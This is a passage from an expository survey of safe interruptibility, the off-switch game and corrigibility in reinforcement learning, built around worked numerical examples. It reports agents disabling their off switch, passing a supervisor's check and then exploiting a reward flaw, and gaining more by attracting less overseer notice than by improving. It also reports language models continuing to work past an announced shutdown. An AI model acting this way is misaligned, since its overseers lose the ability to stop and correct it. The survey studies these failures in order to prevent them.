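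Guo and colleagues come closest to studying this, although their agents navigate websites instead of writing code. They recorded 20 people working with an agent on 400 tasks and trained models to predict at which steps a person would intervene. An agent that used these predictions to decide when to ask for help received usefulness ratings 36.8% higher than the original agent's. However, the agent learned only when to ask for help from the interventions, and did not learn how to do the task better.

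Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a small model to check a coding agent's actions before they take effect. Some of their data came from *SWE-chat*, but the examples in which a person had to help came from questions the agent had asked, not from user interruptions. A language model labelled the other examples.

Training on stops alone is still plausible. Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions is almost a thousand times as large as the 512 human stops in the driving game. The stop rate of 4.5% isn't especially low either. In the simplest version of the TerMDP, with one unknown cost, about 2,300 observations at this rate would give a standard error of 0.1. The harder problem is that coding sessions are rarely alike, so a learner would have to recognise the same mistake in different projects. It would also have to allow for users who weren't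 watching or had changed their minds.

Developers have little reason to infer a user's preferences from the stop alone when the user's next message is available, since it often explains the stop. The exception is when a user interrupts the agent and leaves. Baumann and colleagues found that such endings were among the most common failures in the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. However, the language model that rated the sessions had instructions to mark down abrupt endings, so a low rating isn't independent evidence that the agent did anything wrong.

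## Agents designed not to learn from being interrupted

Learning from stops makes sense only if the stops relate to the agent's conduct. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. But the person still wants the boxes brought in and was only protecting the robot from the rain.

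Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They assume that the designer has already written a correct task reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume instead that the reward leaves out what the overseer dislikes.

### Interruption as an imposed policy

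In this model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy. When the overseer presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff, and later returns to its own. In state s, it takes action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is the chance that situation s triggers an interruption; for example, it might be 1 whenever the overseer has pressed the button. The number θ, between 0 and 1, limits how often a triggered interruption takes effect. Both I and θ are part of the agent's control software, not its environment.

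Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, can rise to 1 on some schedule while the agent still learns to act, whenever it is in control, as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such a schedule must exist for every interruption policy and every rule for triggering interruptions. The definition concerns only behaviour in the limit, so interruptions may still bias the agent early in training.

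Deleting the interrupted runs wouldn't achieve the same thing. If a safety driver takes over whenever a crash is close, only the runs that went well would remain, so a dangerous road would look safe to the agent.

The model also assumes that control software enforces the interruption. Requests are less reliable. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether language-model agents that were checking a server would obey a stop, which is a separate question from what they learn from one. Two older OpenAI models ignored a request to halt in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. A program that ended the agent's loop from outside worked in all 120 runs across six models.

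### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 can earn 0.9 and stay where it is, or earn 1 and move to a second state. In the second state it can earn 1 again, but the overseer may interrupt and force an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, always taking the action that earns 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always staying put is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the overseer interrupts at least half of the visits to the second state, moving there is worth at most 1.75, so the agent earns more by staying put.

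Whether it learns to stay away depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that move each Q-value a little towards a target after every step:

Q-learning: reward + γ · (highest Q-value available in the next state)

Sarsa: reward + γ · (Q-value of the action that actually comes next)

The table shows the Q-values in the first state after long training when the overseer interrupts at least half of the visits to the second state.

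| Algorithm | Move to the second state | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 |
| Sarsa | at most 1.75 | 1.8 |

Q-learning correctly records that the forced action earned 0, but leaves that action out of the target for the previous step because a better one was available. Sarsa includes the forced action in that target, which lowers the value of entering the second state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, a variant that draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, whatever the overseer made the agent do.

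Whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on which equation its algorithm solves. The usual explanation for the difference between agents is off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation fails, because an equivalent of Safe-Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

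Q-learning does not stop an agent from learning from interruptions if the designer writes the stop into the reward or the environment. RLIF also learns off-policy, but it penalises interventions with a reward of −1. If a stop ends the episode and the agent loses the remaining reward, as in the TerMDP, a Q-learning agent will learn from that loss too.

Another approach hides the interruption from the agent. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), pressing the button splits the agent's state in two. The real robot moves away, while the learning algorithm continues with an internal state in which the interruption never happened.

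### How often interruptions may take effect

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, even as its random exploration gradually fades. θ therefore has to stay below 1 during learning, because an agent that was always interrupted at a certain crossing would never see where its own choices there lead.

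One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, θ is 0.93 after a million steps, so the agent ignores about one interruption in 14. Another schedule is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. With c = 1, the agent ignores one interruption in 100 after 10,000 visits. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but leaves it less chance to explore. A safety driver could hardly accept either schedule when the car is near a cyclist. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

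Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible, provided that only its average loss has to vanish over time. No computer could run such an agent, but the proof shows that great ability needn't lead to resistance. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents learning at once. Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure whether methods that adjust the policy directly could easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, which trains the driver in TermPG, is one of these methods.

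### What an agent misses if it ignores interruptions

Langlois and Everitt tested several algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulation and reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives a reward of −3.

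The last column of the table follows from these numbers. An agent that chose reality and never exploited the flaw would average 1.8.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and on-policy equivalent of Safe-Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
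| Direct reward maximisation | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Ordinary Sarsa learned to go where the supervisor didn't intervene. The direct maximiser learned to pass the check and then exploit the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low score, because its repeated failures show the designer that the reward is wrong.

However, an agent designed not to learn from interruptions can also fail to avoid damaging itself. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. The algorithms don't distinguish between losing control to an overseer and losing control through damage. The designer can separate the two by recording the whisky's effects as part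 of the environment, but has to know in advance which losses of control the agent should take into account.

### Why losing reward gives an agent a reason to prevent stops

An agent that does learn from stops has the opposite problem. With the survival probability as its discount factor, the value of a step is

V = r + (1 − p)·V_next

where p is the chance of a stop and V_next is the value of carrying on. Reducing p by 0.1 raises V by 0.1 × V_next, whatever the reason for the reduction. We can split p into two factors:

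p = w·d

where w is the chance that the overseer notices what the agent is doing, and d is the chance that an overseer who notices will end the run. Suppose V_next is 50, w is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so p is 0.1. Behaving better might halve d, which raises V by 2.5. Anything that halves w also raises V by 2.5. If better behaviour costs 2 in task reward and attracting less notice costs 1, the agent earns more by attracting less notice.

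A fixed penalty for stops makes both options more attractive. With a penalty of 20, halving either factor is worth 3.5.

Estimating the hidden costs doesn't reveal whether stops became rarer because the agent behaved better or because the overseer paid less attention. In the TerMDP, an action that makes the passenger less attentive leads to fewer stops, so the agent would infer that the passenger likes it. Avoiding stops serves the overseer only if stops remain a fair measure of conduct, even if it is compatible with maximising reward, as Tennenholtz and colleagues argue.

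In the driving game, the agent can reduce stops only by improving, because it can only change lanes and the simulated passenger sees every coin. In other settings, an agent may be able to affect what the overseer notices, or whether a stop works, more easily than it can improve. The incentive to do so grows with V_next, so it is strongest for an agent with a long run of high reward ahead. In such settings, a fall in the number of stops is poor evidence of improvement, as it was for Pronovost and colleagues' lander, which stayed off the ground. RIFT's weight on the prior policy offers some protection.

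The argument doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence their own off button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running over what it expects after a shutdown will reliably prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button.

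Evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models kept working past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, so some of the apparent resistance probably came from confusion about the instructions.

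Thorstad's main objection to using the theorem as a warning is that it describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that evidence into account.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has no reward of its own and tries to maximise U.

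Suppose U, the action's value to the person, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the action if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, just as someone gains by accepting free advice from an expert.

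The robot gains from waiting only because the veto depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, whatever it was about to do, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once. Similarly, the TerMDP driver's objective counts a passenger's exit only as lost fare, whatever the passenger's reasons.

### Mistaken overseers and overconfident agents

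Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide. But real people make mistakes, and a person might make the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect overseer | Wait for one who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
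| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 60% confident should tolerate an error rate of up to 40%, while one that is 95% confident should tolerate only up to 5%. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that waiting is never its best option if the person is fallible.

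Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their model, adults make mistakes more often when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that model unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of mistakes and any beliefs. The general solution still requires the robot to judge how reliable the person is, and a robot that misjudges this could refuse to defer to a competent adult.

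Overconfidence does the same damage. A robot that is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure acts at once and earns 2 on average, whereas waiting for the fallible person would have earned 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't work, because it then can't tell which action to propose. They found that the loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of actions to choose from.

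The game has only one round. Over repeated rounds, an agent that learns from vetoes becomes more certain, so it has less reason to allow the next one. If the person errs 10% of the time, that reason disappears once the agent is 90% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the switch is the robot's only source of information. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

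Even a perfectly rational person may not know everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
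|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, users of the old system refuse, because agreeing would give an average payoff of −1. Users of the new system agree, and the average payoff across both groups is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore doesn't ask the user half the time, even though the assistant and the user want the same thing.

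The problem goes away if the assistant can tell the user which code it has, because the user can then choose correctly in every case, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that a limited channel sometimes makes the assistant defer less than it would with no channel. They also note that the original result holds only if asking carries no penalty. In the +10 and −10 example, the robot should stop asking once a question carries a penalty of more than 4.

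### Learning from stops without a reason to prevent them

One way to remove the incentive is to compensate the agent for what a stop costs it. If it receives V_next whenever the overseer ends the run, the value of a step becomes

V = r + (1 − p)·V_next + p·V_next = r + V_next

The chance of a stop no longer affects the agent's expected reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Orseau and Armstrong credit Stuart Armstrong with proposing such compensatory rewards in 2015, and Nate Soares and colleagues with applying the idea to a large class of agents. Yudkowsky (2017) describes a similar rule in *Interruptibility*, under which the agent updates after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. Truncation with no penalty for stops has the same effect. An agent compensated in this way also has no reason to protect the off switch, and it learns nothing from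 being stopped.

A designer could still teach such an agent by using stops only as data for estimating hidden costs, then subtracting those costs from the task reward. If fast driving earns 1.5 per step but has a hidden cost of 1, it is worth 0.5, less than gentle driving at 1, whether or not anyone is watching. TermPG with a cost penalty subtracts estimated costs but still counts a stop as lost reward. RIFT uses truncation but keeps a penalty for each stop. The designer would also need cost estimates that the agent can't influence, because an agent that affects how closely the overseer watches also affects which costs the stops appear to reveal.

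The off-switch game instead assumes that the agent aims at what the overseer wants, so it loses nothing from a justified stop. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the agent also needs well-calibrated uncertainty about that aim, and an overseer whose decisions are rational enough to be informative. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an agent to aim at a person's interests is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts a shutdown and neither prevents nor causes one.

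Other proposals also don't rely on uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several separate utilities and includes a formal test of whether the off switch still works. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the framework as lexicographic, meaning no gain in a lower-ranked utility can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one. If a working switch ranked above the fare, no fare would justify disabling the switch.

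Thornley proposes agents that prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent could still learn from stops how to behave within a run, but would have no reason to make the run longer. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds to choose each available length about equally often, while collecting nearly as many coins as that length allowed. Thorstad thinks such agents give up too much reward. If a short run can collect 1 coin and a long one 100, such an agent still picks each half the time and averages 50.5, even when nobody objects to the longer run.
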